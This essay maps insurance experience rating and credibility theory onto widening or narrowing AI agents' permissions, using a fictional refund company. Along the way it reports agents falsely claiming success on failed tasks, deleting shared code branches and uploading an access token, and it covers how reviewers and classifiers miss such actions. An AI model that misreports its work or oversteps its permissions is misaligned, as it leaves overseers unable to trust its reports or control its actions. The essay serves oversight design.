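# Experience rating for AI agents: widening and narrowing permissions by track record

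## What insurers do with a claims record and how it carries over to agent permissions

In experience rating, an insurer adjusts a customer's terms to that customer's own past losses. A driver who has caused three accidents pays more for cover than a neighbour with the same car and a clean history. Companies that deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, must similarly decide how much each agent may do without a person's approval. After a few weeks of work, they have a log of what each agent did and what went wrong. Actuaries, the statisticians of insurance, have worked for more than a century on how far to trust such a record. Their methods suggest a way to widen an agent's permissions while its log stays clean and to narrow them when problems appear.

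### Why an operator might tie permissions to a record

An agent's permissions are the actions that the software around it lets it carry out. The operator, the organisation that deploys the agent, sets these permissions. An online shop's customer-service agent might be allowed to read any order, draft any reply and pay refunds up to €50, with a person approving larger ones. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls permissions "authority" and distinguishes them from competence (what the agent can work out or plan) and affordance (what its tools make possible). An agent can be good at judging refunds and have a working refund tool but still lack the authority to pay one.

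Operators can set permissions separately for each action class, a group of actions with similar consequences. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) uses seven classes: reads, writes that only add data, writes that someone can reverse, destructive operations, small payments, large payments, and commitments to outside parties. A refund below a fixed cap goes through automatically. A larger refund needs room in a risk budget, and if there is none, the software turns it into a draft for a person to approve.

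People already make such decisions, mostly by intuition. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, based theirs on the scope of the action, its risk, the task and the environment. How closely they watched the agent depended on trust, time and fatigue. A written rule that refers to a record depends less on how tired the reviewer is. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives an illustration in which a team reviews a quarter when routine updates to third-party code ran without incident but two changes to the login code raised serious questions. The team then reconsiders the agent's autonomy separately for each kind of work.

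The case for such a rule is that checking everything an agent does limits how much work it can take over, while checking nothing leaves nobody accountable. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, set out to relieve this tension. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an employee with wide access also has professional judgement, a supervisor, and a job and a reputation to lose, and that agents do not bring these restraints with them. Operators therefore have more reason to look at an agent's conduct.

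Zhang and Zhang raise the serious objection that a good history shows an agent is likely to use its authority well, but not that it can withstand an attacker who plants instructions in a web page or an email for it to read. The agent may also have produced much of the favourable evidence itself. They conclude that a record may move authority up and down only beneath a ceiling that no performance can raise. That seems right, and it leaves plenty to decide on the basis of a record. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a survey of agent security research, that an agent can become untrustworthy within a single session, as soon as it reads something corrupt. An operator who reviews the record weekly would catch this too late, so the record can only supplement checks on individual actions.

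Many proposals from 2025 and 2026 base an agent's authority on its track record. For example, *SAFEFLOW* (2025) promotes an agent based on its last 100 operations, *AGENTCAP* (2026) withdraws capabilities as a trust score falls, and *Soei* (2026) ties the autonomy of coding agents to measured evidence. Few of the proposals use actuarial methods, though Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, announces a companion paper on experience rating.

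### How car insurers use a record

French car insurers must all adjust premiums by the same rule, which is explained in Service-Public's government guide, *Bonus-malus in automobile insurance* (2023). The insurer sets a reference premium and multiplies it by a coefficient, which starts at 1. Each year without an at-fault accident multiplies the coefficient by 0.95, and each accident for which the driver is fully responsible multiplies it by 1.25. The coefficient cannot fall below 0.50 or rise above 3.50.

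Suppose the reference premium is €1,000. The driver pays €1,000 in the first year and, if it is clean, €950 in the second. If the driver has an accident in the second year, the coefficient rises to 0.95 × 1.25, rounded down to 1.18, and the third year costs €1,180. Seven clean years would bring the coefficient down from 1 to 0.68. One accident would then raise it to 0.85, and the driver would need four clean years to return to 0.68.

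*Experience Rating and Credibility*, a talk Buhlmann gave to actuaries in 1966, defines experience rating as a system in which the premium of an individual risk depends on that risk's own claims. He said its purpose was to find the correct premium for that risk, not to make drivers pay for the damage they cause, since a customer who pays for all of their own claims has no insurance. The correct premium depends on how likely the driver is to have claims of various sizes in the coming period. Nobody can observe that likelihood directly. Past claims are evidence of it, but often weak evidence, because a safe driver can have an unlucky year.

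Insurers need claims records because drivers of the same age, with the same car and address, still differ in aggression, drinking, reflexes and judgement, which no application form captures. According to the textbook chapter *Bonus-Malus*, claims gradually reveal these hidden traits, and various studies have found that past claims predict future ones better than age, gender or vehicle use. Operators have much the same problem with agents that look identical on paper.

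A bonus-malus system sorts customers into premium classes, moving them towards cheaper cover after periods without claims and towards more expensive cover after claims. According to OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating using Bonus-Malus*, the system is meant to bring each premium closer to the customer's real risk and to encourage careful driving.

Credibility theory addresses how much weight to give a short record. Its estimate lies between the customer's own claim rate and the group's average, and moves towards the customer's own rate as the record grows. OpenActTexts treats the ladder as a version of the individually calculated premium that credibility theory would recommend, simplified so that insurers can sell it.

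### What corresponds to what

| Car insurance | Agent permissions |
|---|---|
| Claim | Incident: an agent action that the operator counts against the record |
| Driving | Exposure: the amount of activity, usually the number of actions taken |
| Claims history | Record: the log of exposure and incidents |
| Premium class | Permission level: one step in an ordered set of permissions |
| Move to a cheaper or dearer class | Promotion to a wider level or demotion to a narrower one |
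| Insurer | Operator, when it sets the levels |
| Policyholder | Agent, operator or vendor |

Exposure deserves more attention with agents than car insurers usually give it. Car policies run for a year, and one person's year of driving is roughly comparable with another's. But one agent may take 500 actions in a week and another 50,000, so two incidents would be a much higher incident rate for the first agent than for the second.

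The last row of the table is the hardest to carry over to agents. A driver who owns and insures a car causes the accidents, pays the premium and can decide to take more care. With agents, these roles are split among several parties. The agent takes the action. The operator writes its instructions, picks its tools and usually bears the loss. Only the vendor, which supplies the underlying model, can retrain it. A permission ladder, a set of permission levels with rules for moving between them, applies most naturally to the agent, because the levels restrict the agent. But if the record is also supposed to make somebody more careful, it has to affect a party that can change its behavior in response.

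Researchers disagree about whether agents respond to such incentives. Shajari holds that agents do not respond to career or reputational incentives in the way people do. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, expect reputation to become an asset in markets where agents compete for tasks. A damaged reputation would then limit an agent's future earnings, giving it a reason to be reliable. Under either view, a record is equally useful for estimating risk, even if the agent doesn't know that its permissions depend on it.

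The vendor's model can also affect that estimate. Chen ran three models under the same rules against a live database. After the software refused an action, the models differed in how many further risky actions they proposed, and Chen concludes that an underwriter should consider which model an agent runs on.

### Two differences

A car insurance premium charges for risk without restricting how people drive, so a driver in the most expensive class can still drive the same car on the same roads at the same speed. If θ stands for everything that makes a driver safe or dangerous, the insurer has to learn about a distribution of claims F(x | θ), which doesn't depend on the premium class. For an agent at permission level ℓ, the distribution is F(x | θ, ℓ), because the level determines which incidents can happen. An agent that may only draft refunds for a person to approve cannot pay one to the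 wrong customer. Thirty weeks without an incident at that level are evidence about its drafts, but only indirect evidence about what it would do with the power to pay.

On the lower tiers that Weber and Taneja propose, a person reviews or approves every output, so the record consists largely of that person's corrections. A low correction rate can mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped reading. On the top tier, the agent works alone and people step in only for exceptions, so an operator who promotes an agent to that tier is relying on a record made under different conditions. After a demotion, the agent's narrower permissions give it fewer chances to cause an incident, so its record will tend to improve even if the agent itself is no better.

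A rising premium gives a driver a reason to slow down, but also a reason to pay for a dented bumper privately and keep the claim off the record. Both effects depend on the driver's choice. A demotion has the advantage of removing the dangerous action however the agent responds. But an insurer that puts a bad driver in a cheap class still collects premiums from everybody, and those premiums pay for the accident. A permission level collects no money, so if the operator promotes the wrong agent, whoever suffers the loss bears it.

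Some designs for agents fall between pricing and permission. Chen's interface deducts the price of each risky action from a limited reserve and blocks the action when the reserve is too small, so the price works as a permission. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes an insurance premium that changes during a session, falling while the agent only reads and rising when it makes an irreversible change. This design is closer to ordinary insurance, and it adds an alert for risky actions that would be hard to undo.

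The other difference is in who, or what, the record describes. A French driver who changes car or insurer keeps the same coefficient, which is reasonable because the person who caused last year's accident will still be driving next year. People change, but slowly. Buhlmann allowed for risks that vary over time, provided the past and future stay connected in some way, such as by a steady trend.

An operator can replace the model behind an agent and keep the agent's name, credentials and clean record. Zhang and Zhang define an agent as the model plus its instructions, memory, tools and planning software, and a change to any of these may alter how it acts. They also describe a case with no parallel in a change of car, where the agent stays identical but its task moves from testing software to releasing it, so the same mistake now reaches customers. *Soei* would demote an agent once an upgrade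 had visibly worsened its results. Zhang and Zhang would suspend its authority, without waiting for results, as soon as a change went beyond those the operator had agreed to in advance.

Insurers have begun to face a version of this problem with self-driving cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) combines a credibility model with a learned measure of similarity between driving conditions, and tests its predictions on cities left out of the data. This is one of the few areas where actuarial work already estimates how relevant old experience is.

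### A company with many refund agents

The running example is a fictional company, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The company runs many agents that handle refund requests, and each agent takes 200 actions a week. Permission levels range from 1, the narrowest, to 4, the widest. Half of the agents are careful and half are careless, which here means only that the careful ones have a lower incident rate.

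| | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per 1,000 actions | 0.26 | 1.44 |
| Expected incidents per week | 0.052 | 0.288 |
| Weeks with at least one incident | 5% | 25% |
| Expected incidents per year of 52 weeks | 2.7 | 15.0 |

The weekly percentages follow from the rates if each of an agent's actions has the same small, independent chance of an incident. A careful agent completes one action without an incident with probability 0.99974, and a week's 200 actions with probability 0.99974²⁰⁰, or about 0.95, so it has at least one incident in about 5% of weeks. The same calculation gives 25% for a careless agent. Real incidents would probably cluster, since one confusing change to the refund policy could cause the same agent several incidents in a day.

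The operator knows that both kinds of agent exist but cannot tell them apart at the start. Insurers have the same problem with new customers. In the textbook chapter *Credibility*, half the drivers in a portfolio average 0.05 claims a year and the other half 0.15, so the insurer has to price every new customer at the average of 0.10. The refund company likewise has to start by assuming a rate of 0.85 incidents per 1,000 actions for every agent, although none of its agents has that rate. The first week of work will do little to distinguish them, because three quarters of the careless agents will finish that week without an incident.

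## Deciding what counts as an incident and who records it

The refund agents' rates of 0.26 and 1.44 incidents per 1,000 actions depend on which events the company counts, what it divides them by, and whom it trusts to notice them. Each of these decisions can change which agent looks safer.

### Choosing the exposure unit

Suppose two refund agents have each taken 10,000 actions, and each session handles one customer's request. Agent A handles complicated requests about expensive goods and takes about ten actions per session, while agent B handles simple requests about cheap goods and takes about four.

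| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 4 | 6 |
| Actions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Refunds paid | €100,000 | €75,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 actions | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Incidents per 1,000 sessions | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Incidents per €100,000 paid | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Agent A looks safer per action and per euro, while agent B looks safer per session. The best unit depends on the permission. An operator deciding whether an agent may pay refunds without approval should count refunds. Sessions are more useful if the agent will handle whole requests unattended, and euros are more useful if the permission has a spending limit. Actions are usually the easiest to count, but an agent that splits its work into many small lookups will have a lower incident rate per action without being safer.

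Sessions are hard to compare across permission levels because an agent with wider permissions may do more in each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions in which users approve the coding agent's actions by hand with sessions in which a classifier, a second model that checks each action, decides. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4% of the automatic ones. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions with the classifier. If automatic sessions also contain more actions, the gap per action is wider than the gap per session. Both percentages cover only flagged sessions, so neither is an incident rate for ordinary use.

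The company also has to decide how to count incidents that share a cause. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, searched a public registry of skills, which are instruction files that agents can install. Among the skills that every scanner had passed, they found 705 with instructions to do something many operators forbid. These came from 135 publishers, and one publisher accounted for 506 of them by repeating the same installation line. Similarly, one badly worded policy might lead 30 refund agents to make the same mistake. Each agent's log should show the mistake, but the company should also record the common cause, or it will demote 30 agents for a fault in its own instructions.

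### What to count as an incident

An operator can define incidents in at least four ways.

| Definition | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | The company pays €300 to the wrong customer | Rare, and often discovered late |
| Action reversed | An employee cancels a refund the next day | Somebody has to notice, and people also reverse correct actions |
| Proposal rejected | A reviewer refuses a draft refund | Depends on the reviewer, and disappears when review ends |
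| Near miss | The payment software blocks a second refund for the same order | Covers only the mistakes that a safeguard can detect |

The operator's definition of an incident has to fit the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of how to evaluate and operate such agents, gives the example of a restart command that finishes without an error while the service stays down. A code change may also pass review and then fail in production, so that the team has to undo it. A log that stopped when the command finished or the review passed would show both as successes.

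The text of a command also may not show everything the command does. In two cases from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Claude Code's automatic check allowed exactly the command the user had asked for, but one command also overwrote a source file and the other deleted three database tables. An operator who judges incidents by what changed would catch both.

The user asked for the command in these cases, so it is also unclear whose incident it is. Anthropic graded its flagged sessions on one scale from 0 to 10 for harm and another for how explicitly the user had requested the action. On the harm scale, 0 was a reversible change in the local workspace, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to the whole company. A harmful action that the user explicitly requested is weaker evidence against the agent than one it chose itself. Anthropic's *How we built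 Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of harmful actions that agents chose themselves, taken from an internal incident log. One agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

In the running example, an incident is any action the agent proposes that breaks the refund policy, even if a reviewer stops it. This keeps the definition the same at every permission level, so the company can compare an agent's record before and after a promotion. The rates of 0.26 and 1.44 are what the company would find if it noticed every incident.

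An experience rating system should not rely on agents to report their own incidents. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' closing messages with the actual state of the simulated environment across thousands of runs. In some customer-service settings, agents claimed success in 45–48% of the tasks they had failed, though in a telecom setting the figure was only 3%. Better sources are the software that carries out the agents' actions and outside evidence such as payment records and customer complaints.

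### Minor incidents as a proxy for serious ones

Serious incidents are usually too rare to rank agents by. Suppose one in 100 incidents at the refund company is serious. A careful agent, with 2.7 incidents a year, would have a serious one about every 37 years, and a careless agent about every 7. Minor incidents provide evidence much sooner. Counting them works well if the agents that make many small mistakes also make more of the large ones.

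Car insurers commonly make a similar assumption. Oh, Kim and Ahn (2020) explain in *Designing a Bonus-Malus system reflecting the claim size* that the standard rules count claims and ignore their size, so a scratched door and a wrecked car move the driver by the same number of classes. That makes sense if the number of claims a driver has is unrelated to their size, but several studies of car insurance data have found that the two are related.

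For the refund company, such a relation could reverse the ranking. If one in 10 of the careful agent's incidents were serious, and one in 100 of the careless agent's, the careful agent would cause 0.27 serious incidents a year and the careless one 0.15. An agent that handles single refunds almost perfectly but occasionally pays a whole batch twice might have a record like the careful agent's.

Actuaries have proposed rules that account for the size of claims as well as their number. Ragulina (2017), in *Bonus-malus systems with different claim types and varying deductibles*, sorts claims into types by amount, and each type moves the driver up by its own fixed number of levels. This gives drivers less reason to hide small claims. Oh and colleagues separate large claims from small ones and show that, with a well-chosen threshold, their rule predicts losses better than one based only on the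 number of claims. An operator can start with a simple count of incidents but should log the size of each one from the beginning, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

### A separate record for each action class

Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one action class at a time, based only on its record in that class. Hundreds of clean restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace a system's passwords. Taneja and Weber also divide the record by resource. In their design, a skill can be allowed to write documentation in one code repository but permanently barred from reading a password file.

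Suppose an agent makes 1,900 order lookups and 100 refunds, and two of the refunds are incidents. Its overall rate is 1 per 1,000 actions, but its refund rate is 20 per 1,000. If it looked up every order twice, its overall rate would fall by almost half, and customers would be no better off. To avoid this, the company has to divide refund incidents by the number of refunds at the same permission level and over the same period. Jarmak warns that an overall rate can also stay flat while one class of action improves and another gets worse. Separate records are shorter, so the estimate for each class is less certain. The running example treats all 200 weekly actions as one class.

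For each proposal, including those nobody carried out, Jarmak would log the action, the permission level in force, the reviewer's decision, any change the reviewer made, the outcome and any later reversal. Suppose an agent proposes 100 refunds. A reviewer approves 80 unchanged, corrects and approves 8, and rejects 7, while 5 expire before review. The share approved unchanged is 80%, but it rises to 91% (80 of 88) if the log omits the rejected and expired proposals.

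Jarmak calls this survivorship bias. It is worse in a log that contains only completed payments, because the log omits the seven rejected refunds and shows eight others only as the reviewer changed them. The approval rate can mislead even when the log is complete. A reviewer might approve every database query an agent writes, but only after correcting which customer's data it uses. The approval rate would be 100%, but the agent would still be unfit to run queries alone. Jarmak therefore tracks how often reviewers modify proposals and what they change.

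### Agent and reviewer in one record

Even a complete log does not solve the central measurement problem. While a person approves each action, the outcomes depend on both the agent and the reviewer, but promotion removes the reviewer. Taneja and Weber point out that if the reviewer was catching the bad actions, a clean run is evidence about the reviewer. The operator has measured the failure rate with review and needs the rate without it. Taneja and Weber know of no way to work out the second from the first using the log alone.

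If an agent proposes incident-causing actions at rate p and the reviewer catches a share c of them, the company has incidents at rate p(1 − c) and the reviewer records corrections at rate pc. The refund agents are an example of how much c affects both rates.

| | Share caught | Incidents carried out per 1,000 actions | Corrections per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent, no reviewer | 0% | 0.26 | 0 |
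| Careless agent, attentive reviewer | 80% | 0.29 | 1.15 |
| Careful agent, perfect reviewer | 100% | 0 | 0.26 |
| Careless agent, tired reviewer | 18% | 1.18 | 0.26 |

If a company judges agents by the harm they cause, a careless agent with an attentive reviewer looks almost like a careful agent working alone, and its incidents will rise fivefold if the company promotes it on that basis. Corrections can also mislead the company, because a careless agent with a tired reviewer looks the same by that measure as a careful agent with a perfect one.

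The two columns add up to the agent's true rate only if the company eventually discovers every incident the reviewer missed. If it discovers a share d of them, the recorded rate is p[c + (1 − c)d]. With a tired reviewer and a tenth of the missed incidents discovered, the careless agent's recorded rate is 0.38 per 1,000 actions, about a quarter of its true rate.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja require an agent's correction rate to fall before it is promoted, but the rate will also fall if the reviewer gradually stops reading. They propose monitoring the reviewer's engagement as well as the agent's work.

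It is hard to tell from approvals how engaged a user is. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts, so a run of approvals may reflect habit more than trust. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often and also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have shifted their attention to the moments that seemed to need it.

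### How often people and automated graders miss errors

The tired reviewer who catches 18% is realistic. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. This comparison may overstate the classifier's advantage, because the testers had no code of their own at risk and Anthropic published the result to support making the classifier the default.

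Academic studies have found higher detection rates, though still far from complete. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the basic checks, which the programmers knew were incomplete. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is of little use. Time spent was a better clue, since they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on the others.

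In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people from outside the software industry supervising a simulated assistant. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. The share ranged from 21% for posting the user's travel plans publicly to 88% for phoning the airport. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since a call to the airport could seem helpful. But if reviewers are so much stricter about some actions than others, an operator needs a separate estimate of c for each action class.

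Part of the difficulty is what reviewers see. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but consequential errors in step-by-step displays of an agent's work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command without its effect on the files. These reports supplement the experiments with evidence from real use. Most empirical research on oversight consists of controlled studies with artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

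The accuracy of automated graders depends on what they are shown. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested them on a simulated refund desk, inserting errors into correct runs so that the right answer was known in every case. One error was to pay a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. If the amount happened to be right, the customer got the same reply as in a correct run. A grader shown only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of four kinds of error that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish bad runs from good ones. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these errors and none of 100 correct runs. It still missed most of the false promises that Mohammadi had inserted into replies.

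On real work, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 cases in which the coding agent had overstepped, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Claude Code's permission checker was wrong about 32 of 76 actions on tasks written to be ambiguous, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026).

Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% is a problem when incidents are rare. Suppose a grader with Anthropic's error rates checked 10,000 actions by each refund agent. It would catch about 12 of the careless agent's 14 incidents and 2 of the careful agent's 3, and would raise about 40 false alarms for each. The careless agent would have about 52 flags and the careful agent about 42, although the careless agent is more than five times as risky. A person therefore has to check the flags before they enter the record.

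### Measuring the agent without the reviewer

One remedy is to insert known errors into the review queue, as Weber and Taneja recommend, and count how many the reviewer catches. The operator can then estimate c and use it to correct the agent's record. If a reviewer catches 4 of 20 seeded errors and makes 0.29 corrections per 1,000 actions, the agent's error rate is about 0.29 ÷ 0.2, or 1.4 per 1,000. But with only 20 seeds, the reviewer's catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, which puts the agent's error rate between roughly 0.7 and 5 per 1,000.

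The seeds also have to resemble the agent's own mistakes. Mohammadi cautions that the mix of inserted errors was unlike what a real agent produces. Each seed should have a matching correct case, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seed. The software must prevent seeds from taking effect and leave them out of the agent's record.

Seeding also changes the reviewer's behavior for a while. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These small numbers suggest that a reviewer who has just seen an obvious seed is unusually alert. Frequent seeds could improve the review while making c look higher than it would be without them. Feedback may have a more lasting effect. After the programmers saw their results for the first three tasks, the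 share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could account for some of this.

A second remedy is to have a separate grader, who doesn't see the reviewer's decisions, check a sample of the agent's original proposals against the refund policy. This estimates p directly and works even if the reviewer approves everything. It depends on the grader being more careful than the reviewer, with more time per case and access to the order history. Some errors only become visible after an action takes effect, so a proposal that the reviewer rejected may never get a definite score. An agent that has just had a refund rejected may also handle the next step differently, and its proposals would then look better than those it would make without review.

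Audits after promotion avoid this last problem, because auditors examine the agent's work while it operates alone. Jarmak advises checking a sample of the cases that automated monitors did not flag, since the flagged cases can't be used to find what the monitors miss. The operator can check risky cases more often if it weights the results afterwards. If auditors check one in ten large refunds and one in 100 small ones, each incident among the large refunds counts as ten, and each among the small ones as 100.

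Audits find incidents slowly. If the refund company checks a random 5% of a careless agent's actions, it looks at ten a week and will find an incident about once every 69 weeks. Across 100 such agents it would find one or two a week, enough to show that the group is riskier than expected but not which agents to demote. Audits also happen after the refunds have gone out. They are therefore most useful as a check on the earlier estimates. If promoted agents have a higher incident rate than the company estimated from their scored proposals, it has been promoting agents on too favourable a record.

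## Estimating an agent's risk from a short record

After five weeks, each refund agent has taken 1,000 actions. Even if the company logs every incident correctly, about half of the agents will have clean records, because 77% of the careful agents and 24% of the careless ones complete 1,000 actions without an incident. Nearly a quarter of the agents with clean records are therefore careless. The observed rate for an agent with a clean record is zero, which is too low for either kind, while the group average of 0.85 incidents per 1,000 actions doesn't use the agent's own record. Credibility theory gives an estimate between the two.

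### Weighing the agent's record against the group

The estimate is a weighted average:

estimated rate = Z × agent's own rate + (1 − Z) × group average

The credibility weight Z lies between 0 and 1. Dean (2005) explains in *Topics in Credibility Theory*, a study note for student actuaries, that there is no reason to look at individual records if everyone in the group carries the same risk, and that a short record is a poor guide to an individual whose results vary widely by chance. Z should therefore be higher when agents differ a lot in risk and lower when each agent's results depend mostly on chance.

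Z depends on three quantities. Let w be the number of actions in the agent's record. Let V be the variance within agents, which measures how much the outcome of a single action varies around the agent's true incident rate, averaged over all agents. Let B be the variance between agents, which measures how much their true rates differ.

The agent's observed rate over w actions misses its true rate by a chance error with variance V/w, since averaging over w independent actions divides the variance by w. The group average misses the agent's true rate by an error with variance B. The two errors are uncorrelated, so the expected squared error of the weighted average is

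Z² × V/w + (1 − Z)² × B

A high Z lets in too much of the chance in the record, and a low Z keeps too much of the group's error. Setting the derivative to zero gives Z × V/w = (1 − Z) × B, and solving for Z gives

Z = w / (w + K), where K = V / B

K is the number of actions at which the agent's record and the group average deserve equal weight.

When a refund agent's action has probability p of causing an incident, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). This is almost exactly p when p is this small, so V is about 0.00085. Both kinds of agent have incident rates 0.00059 away from the average, so B is 0.00059², or 0.000000348. Dividing V by B gives a K of about 2,440 actions, which is 12 weeks of work.

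After 1,000 actions, Z is 1,000 ÷ 3,440, or 0.29. An agent with no incidents gets an estimate of 0.71 × 0.85, or 0.60 incidents per 1,000 actions. If it had one incident, its own rate would be 1.0 and its estimate would be 0.89, slightly above the group average of 0.85. After 4,000 actions without an incident, Z is 0.62 and the estimate falls to 0.32.

There is an easier way to do the same calculation. The group average has the same effect as 2,440 earlier actions with 2.07 incidents among them, so the estimate is

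(2.07 + incidents) ÷ (2,440 + actions)

The company needs to keep only two running totals for each agent. An incident in a record of 1,000 actions raises the estimate by 0.29 incidents per 1,000 actions, compared with 0.16 in a record of 4,000.

### Records of unequal size

Buhlmann's original model assumes that every period of observation is equally informative, which would suit agents that take the same number of actions every week. The Buhlmann-Straub model allows for unequal exposure. It assumes that an agent's true rate stays the same from week to week, but that the variance of its observed weekly rate is inversely proportional to the number of actions that week. Busy weeks therefore count for more, and the formula above uses total exposure instead of the number of weeks.

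Suppose an agent has one incident in 100 actions one week and none in 900 the next. Its weekly rates are 10 and 0 per 1,000 actions, and a simple average would give 5. Weighting each week by its number of actions gives 1 per 1,000, which matches the agent's total of one incident in 1,000 actions. With a K of 2,440, an agent with 500 actions would have a Z of 0.17, and one with 50,000 would have a Z of 0.95.

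Dean's example is a health insurer that expects to pay 2,400 a year per insured person and has a K of 500 people. A client company with 240 insured employees cost 3,000 per employee last year. Its Z is 0.32, so the insurer should expect about 2,595 per employee next year. If the client had 2,400 insured employees and the same cost per employee, Z would be 0.83 and the estimate about 2,897.

Dividing the variance by the number of actions works only if the actions are independent. Suppose refund incidents came in batches of five, because each misread policy affected five customers before anyone noticed. The average rate could be the same, but V would be five times as high and K would be about 12,200. After the first 1,000 actions, Z would be only 0.08. An operator whose agents tend to repeat their mistakes should measure the variance from the log instead of assuming independence.

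### Comparison with the full Bayesian answer

The credibility estimate has the smallest expected squared error of any linear formula, a + b × (observed rate), when the error is averaged over the agents in the group and the records they might produce. Buhlmann showed that this holds whatever the shape of the distributions, so an operator needs only the group average and the two variances.

An operator that knew the probability of the exact record under each possible rate could make a better estimate with a full Bayesian calculation. A careful refund agent has a 0.771 probability of completing 1,000 actions cleanly, and a careless one has a 0.237 probability. Since the two kinds are equally common, the chance that an agent with a clean record is careful is 0.771 ÷ (0.771 + 0.237), or 77%. Its expected rate is 0.77 × 0.26 + 0.23 × 1.44, or about 0.54 per 1,000 actions when calculated without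 rounding, compared with the credibility estimate of 0.60.

| Record | Z | Credibility estimate per 1,000 | Full Bayesian answer per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No actions yet | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 actions, no incidents | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 actions, one incident | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 4,000 actions, no incidents | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 actions, no incidents | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

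The last row shows a weakness of the linear formula. No refund agent has a rate below 0.26, but the credibility estimate keeps falling towards zero as the clean record grows, and it drops below 0.26 after about 5,500 actions. The Bayesian estimate never drops below 0.26 because it is calculated using the fact that there are only two kinds of agent.

Buhlmann preferred to justify an estimate with an argument he credited to Paul Thyrion, that customers with the same claims record should, as a group, pay for their own claims. He did not think a small squared error was enough. The full Bayesian estimate meets Thyrion's condition exactly, but the linear estimate only approximates it. If the company promoted every agent with 1,000 clean actions, and promotion did not change how they worked, those agents would average 0.54 incidents per 1,000 actions. A company that had budgeted for the linear estimate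 of 0.60 would have set aside slightly too much.

In practice, no operator knows that its agents come in exactly two kinds. The textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* shows that the linear estimate equals the Bayesian one if agents' rates instead follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that cannot be negative, and incidents arrive independently. The linear estimate is therefore a reasonable default, although an operator should be suspicious when it falls below the rate of the best agent it has measured over a long period.

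### Agents that are nearly alike

Suppose instead that the two kinds of refund agent had rates of 0.75 and 0.94 per 1,000 actions. The group average would hardly change, at 0.845, but each kind would be only 0.095 away from it. B would be almost 40 times smaller, and K would rise to about 94,000 actions. After 1,000 actions, Z would be 0.01, and a clean record would lower the estimate only from 0.845 to 0.836. An agent would have to work for nine years before its own record counted as much as the group average.

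This may be the more realistic case for an operator that runs many copies of one model with the same instructions and similar work. One copy may have three incidents in a month and another none, but nearly all of that difference would be chance. Demoting the first copy would take away some of its permissions without reducing risk much. The operator would learn more from the combined record of all the copies, if pooling their records is sound.

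The operator also has to find out which case it is in. Chance makes its agents' observed rates differ more than their true rates do, so the operator has to subtract the spread that chance alone would produce. In an example from Dean, one policyholder had 0, 3 and 0 claims in three successive years, and another had 2, 1 and 2. Their averages are 1 and 1.67, but each one's yearly results vary so much that the estimated variance between the two policyholders is negative. A negative estimate gives no evidence that their true rates differ, so Dean treats it as zero, which makes Z zero as well.

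The estimate improves slowly as the number of agents grows. If the refund company had 100 agents with 1,000 actions each, its estimate of B would typically be wrong by about half the true value. K could easily come out at 1,600 or 5,000, which would give a 1,000-action record a weight of 0.38 or 0.17. Dean points out that the formula is no longer strictly the best linear one when K is itself estimated, though actuaries generally accept the result.

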